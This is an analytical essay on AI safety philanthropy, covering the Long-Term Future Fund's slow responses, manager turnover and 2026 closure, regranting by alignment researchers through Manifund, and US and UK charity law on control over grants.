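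The median response time may understate the wait for someone with a serious proposal, because it includes instant rejections. Bergal's post and Zhang's each drew a request in the comments for the full distribution and for separate figures on accepted applicants.

The fund also missed its own targets. When EA Funds let people apply at any time, it aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all within 42. The median was 29 days, so more than half missed the first target. In September 2023 the fund still promised on its application form to reply within eight weeks, which was roughly the average wait. A critic at the question session pointed this out and said that some applicants had to send several emails after the deadline and then wait weeks longer.

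One member of the team accepted the criticism. Another thought it unfair, having heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. A commenter who had raised money for charities guessed that 80% of foundations take longer than two months. This was a reasonable defence of the fund's speed, but it didn't help applicants who had planned for an eight-week wait. The team agreed that it should have set more accurate expectations.

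Bergal had already strengthened the warning on the form. The fund used to tell people with urgent requests that it "may or may not" answer in time. In the new version, it told them that it was short of capacity and encouraged them to apply elsewhere as well.

### Rolling applications

By the end of 2021, the fund had stopped running three application rounds a year, although EA Funds had published a calendar of rounds up to October 2022. Each decision in that calendar was due about 26 days after a deadline, so managers could keep those weeks free and mostly ignore applications the rest of the time. Under the new system, every application had its own deadline.

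Bergal had pushed for the change, and she credited Ozzie Gooen with the idea. In 2023 she still thought it had increased the fund's impact considerably. Other funders either had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work, so the LTFF saw projects that they didn't.

Applicants probably gained on average too. Deadlines in the old calendar were 14 to 18 weeks apart, so someone who needed money at a random time of year would have waited about eight weeks for the next deadline and almost four more for a decision. Even the 54-day mean is shorter than that total of roughly twelve weeks. But applicants no longer had a known date for the answer, which matters to someone deciding whether to accept a job or a PhD place.

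Demand was already rising before the switch away from rounds. The fund received 129 applications in its first round of 2021, compared with an average of about 70 per round in 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Returning to rounds would have made the work easier to schedule, but the fund would still have had far more of it than before.

### The chair as bottleneck

The fund received about 17 applications a week in the year to March 2023. If the managers rejected a fifth immediately, about 14 a week still needed a second reading, which Bergal usually did.

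If she took 15 minutes when she trusted the summary and an hour when she didn't, as imagined earlier, five hours a week would be enough only if at most one application in seven needed the full hour. If two in seven did, each week she would get through fewer than 11 and the backlog would grow by more than three.

Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, which she joined in April 2021, two months after becoming chair, according to EA Funds. In September 2023 a colleague attributed some of the fund's past problems to her uncertainty about whether her work there was worth more than her day job. Given how much money each organisation moved, the colleague thought a fifth hour a week on the LTFF should matter more than a fortieth at Open Philanthropy, but admitted not knowing what she did at Open Philanthropy. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame, as the person most responsible both for running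 the fund and for the increase in applications.

Automatic reminders did not solve the problem. When a commenter suggested them, a team member replied that the fund already had them. Another reply suggested that a manager who ignores one deadline finds the next easier to ignore, and that this can spread through a team.

### After FTX

FTX's collapse in November 2022 made the queue worse. More people applied because they had lost another source of money. Decisions became harder because funding one applicant now more often meant refusing another good one. At least one manager was also overwhelmed dealing with the aftermath.

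The shortage of money caused delays too. In 2023 EA Funds estimated that the LTFF could usefully give away $1 million a month but would receive about $360,000 a month, two-thirds of it in matching funds from Open Philanthropy. When applications would have passed the old funding threshold but not the new one, managers held on to them in case more donations arrived, or tried to find them another funder. Fundraising also took time that managers could have spent on applications.

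Zhang and colleagues counted 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, or 75 a month, a slightly higher monthly rate than in the year covered by Bergal's figures. The fund approved only 19% of them, about half the 37% that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had reported in *April 2023* for January 2022 to April 2023.

A member of the fund's team argued in September 2023 that the fund would have been handling the basics very well if its volume had not grown about fivefold in one to two years. The critic thought this growth could excuse problems for a couple of months but not for eight months to two years, by which time the fund should have adapted. Bergal's description of the fund's structure supports the critic. With part-time hours, a lack of formal management and dependence on the chair, the fund would have been poorly equipped to handle that many applications even without FTX.

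### Who left

| Manager | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Wage | By June 2020 | By February 2021 |
| Helen Toner | By June 2020 | By May 2021 |
| Adam Gleave | By May 2021 | By August 2023 |
| Evan Hubinger | 2021 | By August 2023 |
| Becca Kagan | After June 2020 | By August 2023 |
| Asya Bergal | June 2020 | Planned for October 2023 |

The exact dates of most departures are not public. Bergal, who succeeded Wage as chair, wrote that managers had generally left to concentrate on their other work. The table omits several guest managers who joined and left during the same period. Habryka is the only manager from the 2019 committee who was still there when the fund closed.

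Bergal left for a different reason. After the Future Fund shut down, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted to be more clearly independent of each other, so they decided that the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, should step down.

Turnover also wasted work. When a manager left, the fund lost their knowledge of past applicants, and applicants seeking renewals might have to explain their projects again to a new investigator.

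### Clearing a queue and choosing from it

The fund rejects most applications, including about seven in ten in 2022–23, its busiest year. Someone still had to read and decide on each rejected application, so a manager with only five hours in a week might spend most of them on projects the fund would never support.

A regrantor can ignore those projects. Thomas Larsen, who has also held two of these roles, co-wrote the fund's grant reports in 2023 and 2024, then gave away $100,000 as a Manifund regrantor in the 2025 cycle.

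The difference also affects how fast each system looks. Manifund promises to deliver money within a week of a regrantor recommending the grant. A proposal that no regrantor chooses may sit on the website for months without an answer, and nobody includes it in an average. The LTFF owed every applicant a decision, so all its difficult cases made it look slower. A fair comparison would measure how long applicants waited before they could safely give up on each funder.

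Bergal expected the fund to miss some good applications if it switched to regranting, but she thought the switch might still be better overall because managers could sustain it. She left the decision to her successor.

### Looking for a full-time chair

In October 2023 the fund offered between $120,000 and $240,000 a year for a full-time chair, starting with a three-month trial. It planned to interview about 30 candidates and pay them to do trial tasks. Zhang estimated that a good chair could be worth between $500,000 and $5 million a year through better decisions and new donors.

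The advertisement described an imagined working day for the chair. The chair evaluates an urgent request because its investigator is on holiday, runs the weekly meeting, votes on grants and hears a whistleblower's complaint about a grantee. The day ends at 11 pm after a call to a donor in Eastern Europe. Zhang, who wrote it, warned that it assumed "a more competent LTFF than currently exists".

The fund wanted a chair with a fairly deep understanding of AI alignment or another emerging science, for instance from three years of research, and experience leading a large project. The chair also had to be comfortable raising money, settle disputes among stakeholders and reliably meet deadlines. Few people fit that description, and those who do can usually get a research or management job that doesn't involve working through other people's backlog. The salary helped the fund compete with those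 jobs but didn't remove the reason earlier managers had left.

The fund also had no agreed strategy for a new chair to inherit. The managers disagreed about how much to focus on AI, how much to spend on independent researchers, and whether the fund should be willing to oppose the large AI companies more directly.

The fund extended its application deadline from 23 October to 17 November. By 21 November it had evaluated the first batch but had not completed the hire, and it invited late applications. By its report on grants up to March 2024, it had stopped considering new candidates. Parikh was interim chair, and Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time with a focus on the LTFF. Parikh was still leading the fund when it closed in 2026, so the fund apparently never hired an outside chair, though it did gain a second full-time person.

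The fund also recruited more part-time help. Six people signed the April 2023 grant report and nine signed the next one. The fund's short list of team introductions in September 2023 included only Bergal, Zhang, Parikh and Habryka. Many of the other signers, such as Lawrence Chan, were guests with jobs elsewhere, so having more signers didn't necessarily mean that many more hours of work.

In September 2023, a member of the team argued for going back to application rounds if the fund didn't find more full-time staff within a few months. The fund kept rolling applications until it closed. One manager had been hearing proposals to replace the LTFF since early 2022, but the larger organisation that was supposed to take over its work never did.

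### From 263 grants to 20

The fund's activity then dropped sharply. Manifund found 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.16 million, in EA Funds' public database, compared with the 327 grants the fund paid out in the sixteen months to April 2023.

The decline seems real, not a result of missing records. The database lacks about 123 of the fund's 823 lifetime grants, but a separate EA Funds payout chart that includes the missing grants gives the same figures for 2025. For 2026, the database lists 13 grants worth $0.69 million, while the chart shows 18 worth $1.52 million.

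The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, enough for three years at the 2025 rate, so lack of money does not fully explain its low spending that year. Some of the money may have arrived late, but in 2023 the managers had been sure they could spend $1 million a month on good projects. More likely, the managers had less time for grants, received fewer good applications as other funders expanded, or avoided grants that were hard to process. No published figures on applications or hours in 2025 show how much each cause mattered, and the last detailed grant report ends in March 2024.

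### The closure

The managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one manager's reasons and notes that colleagues might disagree with some of them.

In 2017 few other funders made AI safety grants. By 2026 several had programs that handled many small requests for research, policy work and career changes. BlueDot Impact alone had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, compared with the LTFF's 823 in nine years, though most of BlueDot's were very small. Almost all of them were made that year. In 2023 Bergal had hoped that other funders would take over the LTFF's niche and reduce its workload to a sustainable level. They took over the niche three years later, when the fund was already making very few grants.

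The managers also had other work that they thought would achieve more, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Legal friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism had discouraged them from making some of their favourite kinds of grant. The announcement defended the fund's reliance on part-time judgement, so a preference for full-time grantmakers was not among the managers' reasons for closing it.

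It didn't list slow responses or the failed search for a chair among the reasons. But the fund's main staffing problem since at least 2021 had been managers leaving for work they valued more, and in 2026 the remaining managers decided together to do the same.

### Dividing $3.7 million

Donors had trusted particular people with their money, so the managers kept control of $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the balance. They planned to spend it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, which aim to benefit future generations. The remaining $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund.

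Lightcone Commons lists a contribution from the LTFF of around $2 million. If both estimates are right, about $0.8 million was left for grants through the old process. Applicants who had agreed to share their proposals didn't need to apply again, because the managers sent almost all of those applications to Lightcone Commons. The LTFF also promised to answer every live application itself. As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grants from the round, so readers could not yet see how many of these applicants got money.

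Habryka ran the platform that received the money and was one of the managers deciding where it should go. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter approved of the waiver but thought a bigger conflict remained, because evaluators were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people they funded. The commenter considered such conflicts unavoidable in a field this small, and acceptable if people acknowledged them.

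The arrangement also gave the managers the freedom Bergal had considered giving them in 2023, because evaluators at Lightcone Commons don't have to work through a queue of applications. Some managers also planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which currently considers only projects it finds itself.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the new fund on 11 August 2026 with a narrower scope, supporting biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most grants will be between $10,000 and $150,000. The fund has $0.9 million from the LTFF, enough for about 25 grants of the LTFF's usual size, and is raising more.

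Lundin, its head, previously led the AI grantmaking program at the Astralis Foundation. Loïc Watine directs EA Funds as a whole, and Parikh advises the new fund part-time. The search for an associate program officer had closed by November, but Manifund still counted Lundin as the only full-time staff member.

One person working 40 hours a week provides less time than the 60 weekly hours Habryka estimated for the LTFF. An associate spending 80% of a full-time job on grants would bring the total to 72 hours. If as many people apply, the new arrangement will therefore provide only slightly more time for each application. Its main advantage should be that the same people work every week, know which decisions are due and have a manager who notices delays.

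The fund still accepts applications at any time, a policy that made the LTFF both useful and hard to run. At launch, EA Funds said it wouldn't publish response times until it could stand behind them. By November the fund was quoting six to eight weeks and warning on the application form that waits could be longer. That is slower than the LTFF's old median of about four weeks, though a new fund with one full-time grantmaker and unfinished procedures could reasonably be slow at first.

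EA Funds asked people to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports, which will include response times and representative explanations of grants. It promised the first report before the end of 2026 and had not published it as of 1 November. The public database also showed no grants from the new fund, but it had no third-quarter entries for any of EA Funds' programs. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund, so its donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the fund without recommending it.

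## Active alignment researchers as part-time grantmakers

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Caleb Parikh argued that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about what to fund. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and few know any area deeply unless they worked in it for years beforehand. This makes it hard to back a promising idea that other people overlook or look down on. He also thought they were slow to change direction, because they have made commitments to people in the field and have to seek out information that people doing the work come across anyway.

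Parikh still thought focused staff were better at getting through large numbers of small grants. They would probably be well suited to assessing our researcher's $25,000 request if the plan were conventional, but an unusual plan might need a reviewer who had tried something similar.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have also made grants. They include Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who lead teams at Anthropic; Neel Nanda, who leads one at Google DeepMind; Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI; and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. All five manage people as well as doing research. Manifund considers this an advantage because managers come across more projects and people in their daily work.

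### What researchers know

Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. When Hoogland wanted to study how a neural network's internal structure changes during training in 2023, Hubinger became the main funder of a $143,200 grant, which helped start Timaeus. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson of Manifund calls this the ideal use of regranting. Donors can learn from public sources that Hubinger is an expert, but not which of his former students is worth funding.

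Hobbhahn learned about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism because its journalists had contacted him for articles. He noticed that they had read the research and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with, and he gave the center $10,000. Gleave put $25,000 into an interpretability project partly because it was an obvious next step that nobody else seemed to be taking. A program officer could get the same information by asking either of them, but would first have to know to ask.

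Reading applications also teaches grantmakers things that researchers may miss. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the open application form had shown her what people wanted to work on, which helped in her job at Open Philanthropy. Researchers can also know too little to judge some grants. When Gleave gave Timaeus $50,000, he wrote that he had not had time for a thorough evaluation, did not understand the underlying theory well enough to judge it, and did not want others to defer to him on the research.

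### The first $100,000

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This argument relies on diminishing returns. If everyone funds their best opportunities first, a researcher who is a worse grantmaker overall can still make a few grants that are better than the professional's weakest ones.

Suppose a professional grantmaker gives away $10 million a year, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line from 10 to 2. The first dollar a researcher gives away is worth only 5, and the value of each additional dollar falls to zero at $250,000.

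| Money | Average value per dollar |
|---|---|
| Professional's first $100,000 | 9.96 |
| Professional's last $100,000 | 2.04 |
| Researcher's first $100,000 | 4.00 |
| Researcher's second $100,000 | 2.00 |

Moving $100,000 from the professional to the researcher almost doubles what that money achieves. Moving another $100,000 slightly reduces the total, so the case for giving researchers small budgets doesn't necessarily apply to large ones.

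The claim depends on the professional's last grants being much weaker than the first. A foundation that is short of staff may stop making grants while it still has excellent projects to fund. If its last dollars were worth 6, the researcher's would be worth less, but giving the foundation more money wouldn't help if it had no time to spend it.

The researcher also has to fund projects that the professional would have missed. If the professional would have funded the same projects, the researcher's $100,000 only frees money for the professional's next-best grants, which are worth about 2 per dollar. If a program has twenty researchers who all know the same students, most will find that someone else has already funded their best idea.

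Joel Becker tested part of this in 2023, although he was not then an alignment researcher. He expected his unusually large professional network to give him an advantage. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* lists eight of his grants, worth about $51,000. Only one came from asking his network for recommendations, and only the grant to Rob Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. Becker expects returns to fall faster for one regrantor than for a central fund, because each regrantor sees fewer opportunities. His experience suggests that a regrantor, at least a generalist, can run out of private knowledge well before granting $100,000. A specialist who mentors many newcomers might have more.

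### The cost of an hour

Bergal doubted that people doing good research should take on the extra work of a fund manager, though others at the LTFF disagreed. An hour of a senior researcher's time may be worth far more to the field than their hourly pay.

The table shows estimates of how much better a researcher's grants must be to make up for the lost research. The regrantor works the five hours a month that Manifund suggests. The fund manager works five hours a week for 50 weeks and directs a sixth of the $9.1 million that the LTFF granted in the year to March 2023. Hobbhahn tells applicants that he doesn't intend to spend more than five minutes on each grant, so his row uses about an hour for eleven payments. The values of a research hour are invented.

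| Role | Hours a year | Dollars moved | Dollars per hour | Improvement needed at $200 an hour | Improvement needed at $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantor | 60 | $100,000 | $1,700 | 12% | 60% |
| LTFF manager | 250 | $1.5M | $6,000 | 3% | 17% |
| Hobbhahn's five-minute limit | 1 (in total) | $87,500 | $87,500 | 0.2% | 1% |

In the first row, the regrantor gives up 60 hours of research worth $200 an hour, or $12,000 in total. To make up for this, their grants have to achieve 12% more than the same $100,000 would have achieved with another funder.

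The LTFF manager moves more money per hour than the regrantor, so serving on the committee could be the better use of a researcher's time if the fund is busy. But committee work takes four times as many hours, which helps explain why researchers were reluctant to join.

Hobbhahn's row looks best because the calculation counts only time. Five minutes is enough if he already knows the applicant, as he did in some cases. He gave $20,000 in two payments to a developer whose earlier software he admired, making the second after a successful first month. He usually gave less when he knew less about the applicant or project. He limited one grant to $2,000 because he couldn't tell how quickly the applicant worked, and gave $3,000 to another project without checking the person running it.

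Manifund argues that regranting doesn't take experts away from their jobs, since they can watch for opportunities while they work. It also points out that good program officers are hard to find because the people with enough knowledge could be doing research instead. A researcher who becomes a full-time grantmaker gives up about 2,000 working hours a year, which is about the total time that 33 regrantors spend at five hours a month each.

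Even so, Becker found that regranting "really was a time-suck". He didn't regret it, because he would otherwise have spent the time reading posts irrelevant to his decisions. Regranting harms research only if it takes time from it, and an evening spent reading proposals may do much less harm than a morning away from an experiment. Regrantors can also choose to read proposals after a conference deadline, while fund managers have to consider the applicants' deadlines too.

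### Gleave in both roles

Gleave says he was an LTFF manager from February 2020 to January 2022, but Bergal recalls that he joined after she did in June 2020. In 2023 he became a Manifund regrantor with $400,000 to give away.

Gleave made two grants, totaling $35,530, and the remaining $364,470 went back to Manifund. He may have lacked time or good projects, or the donor may have set a deadline. A regrantor can make so few grants without keeping anyone waiting, whereas a fund manager who handled only two applications in that time would have left a queue of applicants. Gleave lost nothing by being inactive, but 91% of the donors' money sat unused for months.

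He later received another $225,000 and had given away $102,102 of it by about late 2024. The five grants included $38,952 to Alex Lintz, who had tried to start an organisation expecting funding that fell through, and $1,500 for a researcher to present a theoretical paper at a conference.

His experience at the LTFF remained useful. He set the stipend for the interpretability project using the fund's usual rate for junior independent researchers, which he put at $6,000 to $9,000 a month. He did more checking than Hobbhahn's five minutes would allow before paying $10,530 for a guide to singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's work. He compared the author's requested pay with PhD stipends and salaries at research organisations.

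### Grants by researchers and by others

Nanda, Perez and Hobbhahn made grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, but Gleave and Hubinger did not. The table compares the first three with the other regrantors, using the rounded amounts in Manifund's grant index. Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen have their own column because their many small grants would otherwise hide what everyone else did. The last row is a rough classification, based mostly on project titles.

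| | Nanda, Perez and Hobbhahn | Kidd and Chen | Other regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 34 | 68 | 44 |
| Total | $643,000 | $306,000 | $1,034,000 |
| Mean grant | $19,000 | $4,500 | $23,500 |
| Median grant | $9,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Share for technical research and software | 28% | 41% | 39% |

The three researchers made grants of about the same size as most other regrantors did, but a smaller share of their money went to technical work. The share was smaller mainly because Nanda and Perez gave $300,000 to Forethought, which does research on strategy. Excluding Forethought, about half of their money went to technical work. Their other large grants included Nanda's $60,000 for the Asterisk blogging fellowship and $50,000 for philanthropic advising.

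The other regrantors also had varied interests. Gavin Leech gave $97,000, more than half of his total, to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new researchers. Some people in the last column, including Ngo and Becker, do research themselves, so the comparison is between three leaders of technical alignment work and a mixed group.

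If researchers favour their own specialties, their grants should tend to be close to their own work. Nanda works on interpretability, Perez on adversarial robustness (making models harder to manipulate), and Hobbhahn on evaluations and scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Judging by titles and stated reasons, 13 of their 34 grants were in these fields, but those grants made up only about 13% of the money. Including several borderline grants by Nanda raises that share to about 19%.

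Hobbhahn stayed closest to his field, which received eight of his ten grants and 58% of the money. He had said in advance that he would fund research on evaluations and scheming, usually with $1,000 to $20,000 per project. His $25,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure was outside those topics and above that range. Perez gave only $10,000 of his $110,000 to work close to his specialty. It went to Transluce, because he admired its automated methods for finding weaknesses in models. He later added grants for evaluating AI on animal welfare and for extending the screening of synthetic DNA orders to more countries.

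Becker's grants were at least as close to his own work. He was then at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and about a third of his money went to AI Digest and a project on offensive cyber capabilities. He cited his work on evaluations as part of his reason for the AI Digest grants.

From mid-2024 until the 2025 cycle began, Nanda gave about $118,000, at least 69% of it for interpretability. In the 2025 cycle, about 5% of his $450,000 went to projects with a clear connection to interpretability. He may have already funded the best projects in his own network and begun looking elsewhere. He may also have changed his mind about what mattered, or interpretability researchers may have found other funders. After the cycle, he gave $20,400 to two more interpretability projects.

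Researchers sometimes fund ideas they don't believe in. Gleave gave about $70,000, half of his total by late 2024, to research directions whose value he openly doubted, because he thought other people's enthusiasm justified exploring them. He was less independent in his choice of people, disclosing connections with the recipients of four of his seven grants, such as having supervised them or advised their organisation. Hubinger was normally sceptical of independent alignment research, but supported Lawrence Chan because of Chan's record and a recommendation from someone he trusted, according to his write-up for Manifund.

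The clearest case of a researcher favouring his own work involved someone outside this group. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a publishing project at the center. Manifund lets regrantors fund projects they are involved in if the projects pass a stricter review, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent, but also thought that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's organisation could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the project was only a couple of weeks old and that one of his earlier grants would have been a fairer example.

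Richardson also questioned Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI, a French policy organisation, because its leaders seemed inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave replied that it was one of very few effective policy groups in the EU and couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy. Chen noticed that the grants Richardson considered weaker fits for regranting were all for $100,000 or more and went from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an established organisation. A researcher with no time to look for new projects can still give to a well-known organisation, but donors then gain little from the researcher's private knowledge.

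## Who legally controls the money

When a Manifund regrantor offers our researcher $25,000, the offer is legally only a recommendation. Donors gave the money to a charity, which now owns it, and the charity's board is responsible for how it is used. Manifund reviews the regrantor's recommendation before paying the grant. It reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to regrantors often.

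The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended grants for the same reason. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, a recommendation is advice to Tallinn and Moskovitz, who still own the money after the recommenders finish.

### Control and discretion under US law

US charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may give money to people and organisations that are not charities, on conditions the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set out in Revenue Ruling 68-489 in 1968. The charity must keep control and discretion over how recipients use the money, and keep records showing that the money served charitable purposes. If a charity forwards a donation to whomever the donor names, the IRS can treat the donation as a gift to that person, and the donor loses the tax deduction.

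A board may appoint a committee, let staff approve routine payments and accept nearly all recommendations, as long as it remains free to reject any recommendation. A charity that reads each proposal and agrees 99% of the time is in a stronger legal position than one that promised in advance to fund whatever a regrantor chose.

Donor-advised funds have stricter rules. These are accounts that a charity owns but links to particular donors, who expect to advise on how the charity invests or grants the money. Donors can appoint someone else to advise for them. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have their own restrictions. The table shows how the rules would affect a grant for AI safety research.

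| Recipient | Public charity's general funds | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researcher | Allowed, with records of the purpose and the selection | Not allowed | Allowed if the IRS approved the selection procedure in advance |
| Company or other non-charity | Allowed for charitable work | Allowed with "expenditure responsibility" | Allowed with "expenditure responsibility" |
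| Ordinary US public charity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Expenditure responsibility means the funder investigates the recipient before paying, signs a written agreement and collects reports on the spending. A donor-advised fund can support an individual's project by paying a fiscal sponsor, which then becomes responsible for supervising the money.

### Trustees' duties in the UK

In England and Wales, a charity's trustees are the people with general control of its administration. They must use its money only for its purposes and for the public benefit, and must take reasonable care. They can delegate decisions to staff or committees but remain responsible for them.

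Effective Ventures applied these duties to EA Funds and its other projects through several layers of delegation. Three trustees governed the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), which gave £13.4 million in grants in the year to June 2025, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. A formal scheme adopted in early 2023 set out which powers the board delegated to the director of operations and the head of each project. The charity made grants only where it saw a clear connection to its charitable objects and main areas of work.

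Those objects include making charities more effective, educating people about the ethics of careers, and relieving poverty. None mentions AI, but a general clause lets the trustees pursue any purpose that counts as charitable in English law. An AI safety grant could therefore qualify as, for instance, research or education that benefits the public.

### Which rules apply to which program

The Long-Term Future Fund fell under UK or US rules depending on which charity paid a grant. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) was formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its US affiliate was called Centre for Effective Altruism USA. The two charities jointly sponsored several projects. In November 2023 the UK trustees decided to move all their projects into new organisations, and EA Funds prepared to merge with today's Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund's closing announcement describes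 legal risk to the Centre but does not identify which country's rules caused it.

Manifund is a US 501(c)(3) organisation. Its regranting page doesn't state whether it treats any regrantor's budget as a donor-advised fund, and the answer could differ between budgets. The arrangement looks like a charity taking expert advice if Manifund chooses the regrantor and fills the budget from pooled donations, but more like a donor-advised fund if one donor supplies the budget and nominates the person who spends it. The difference matters because Manifund often pays individuals, which a donor-advised fund can't do.

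SFF's legal position is harder to establish, because public descriptions of the 2026 round name Tallinn and Moskovitz as the funders but don't make clear whether they pay personally, through foundations or from donor-advised funds. SFF requires individuals to find a fiscal sponsor, which would make sense if the money came from a donor-advised fund, but also if it came from a foundation that didn't want to seek IRS approval for a selection procedure.

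Lightcone Commons promises funders full control over their giving and asks for no commitment in advance. Funders who pay a project directly follow the rules that govern their own money. If the payment goes through Lightcone's charity, the charity must also satisfy the control and discretion rule.

### What the host checks

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) illustrates the work a host takes on. The fund's managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, 20 of them to individuals, who were to receive 73% of the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check every grant.

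Some purposes were easier to check than others. Tessa Alexanian's $26,250 would pay for a one-day biosecurity meeting, and a reviewer could see whether it took place. Eli Tyre's $30,000 was "broad project support" for work on rationality and community building. Habryka wrote that recipients of the grants he described had to spend the money "in some fashion" on the project they had applied for, and follow any further legal restrictions from the Centre.

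The host also has to respect what donors gave the money for. For example, Lucius Caviola was to receive $50,000 for postdoctoral research on the psychology of effective altruism and of concern for the long-term future. The Long-Term Future Fund split the cost with the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for community projects, because some of the research suited one fund better and some suited the other.

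A grant may benefit its recipient, but US and UK law both forbid charities from serving private interests at the expense of their charitable purpose. Personal ties make this harder to judge. For example, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a software company. Zhu disclosed the connection, and it didn't make the grant improper, but a careful host would want someone else to decide whether the amount was reasonable.

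Companies raise a similar problem because a grant can enrich their shareholders. Manifund considers grants to companies after due diligence. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures would by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that Coefficient wanted to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

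Grants across borders require more paperwork because the host has to know who will receive the money, whether sanctions forbid the payment, and how it will find out what the recipient did with it. The 2019 round, for example, included a workshop for Europeans interested in AI governance and a plan to give books to contestants at mathematics olympiads in Kyiv and Saint Petersburg.

Political work has firmer limits. A US charity can't support or oppose a candidate for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its activities. UK charities may campaign for changes in the law that further their purposes, but they can't support a political party or candidate. A charity in either country could normally fund a study of how liability law should treat AI companies. If the researchers then urge legislators to vote for a particular bill, a US charity has to count what it spends on that as lobbying.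 Manifund generally doesn't allow donations to campaigns or lobbying.

A lawful grant can still embarrass the host charity. The $28,000 olympiad grant would supply 650 contestants with copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction. Habryka thought the book taught scientific thinking. He didn't know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, and had no strong endorsement of the team, but he was comfortable recommending the grant because he saw limited potential for harm. The charity's lawyers and press staff might have been less comfortable with it.

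The managers published the 2019 announcement before the checks were complete, so it does not show whether the Centre refused any of the 23 grants. They labelled the $923,150 "Total distributed", which suggests that they expected few refusals. A grant's absence from EA Funds' public database would not reliably show that the Centre refused it, because the database is incomplete and the applicant might have withdrawn after the announcement.

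### The grants Parikh stopped considering

Even a complete count of refusals would miss part of the effect of these checks, because a manager who expects a grant to cause months of legal work may never bring it to a vote. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh wrote that over time he had shaped what he was willing to consider around the Centre's "operational realities".

According to Parikh, most of the fund's grants were well within what the Centre could do, but a meaningful share of the ones that excited him most were legally complex or risky for the Centre's reputation. His examples included payments to individuals and companies, and work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy. Many of these grants took disproportionate time and exposed the Centre to disproportionate risk.

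Parikh thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre, though not one he wanted to make himself. The Centre has many programs besides grantmaking, and a legal or public failure in one could damage the rest. He could instead work through arrangements with fewer of these constraints. He understood that other managers had similar preferences, but he wrote only for himself. He didn't name any grants he had dropped or estimate how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how much the fund's grantees or the field lost.

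Parikh did not expect the Transformative AI Fund to inherit the problem. Unusual grants remain within its scope, and EA Funds and the Centre are working on better procedures for them. He also pointed out that Lightcone Commons can support companies, organisations outside the US and 501(c)(4)s, US non-profits that can lobby without the limits on charities. But donors gave the Long-Term Future Fund's balance to a charity, and it remains charitable money even when managers spend it through another platform. Tallinn could give his own money to a lobbying group much more freely.

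### Refusals at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The main dispute at SFF in 2026 was more about harm and responsibility than charity law. The fund's operating company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), arranges the grants that the process produces. In September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the company had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended for funding. Manifund quotes him as saying that the process had also caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators".

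SFC said it set limits because it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Applicants can easily predict how SFC will apply the rule on violence. Applying the other rule requires predicting how the public will react, and people who disagree about AI policy may reasonably disagree about which campaigns would break it.

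SFC also defended its right to refuse in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), explaining that it takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps arrange and is free to act or not act. The company is most likely to object when it thinks the risks of harm outweigh the benefits. Because SFC can stop a harmful project that only one recommender supported, the S-Process has a protection against the unilateralist's curse that its calculation doesn't provide.

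Two recommenders criticised the policy in July, before the final decisions. One, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, objected to confusing new rules on eligibility, some of which were meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. He argued that the rules wasted evaluators' time, created uncertainty for applicants and others, and risked missing good grants. He did not object to funders having the last word. The other wrote in the comments that SFF had suggested she wait until it settled its policy in September before writing about the issue that concerned her most.

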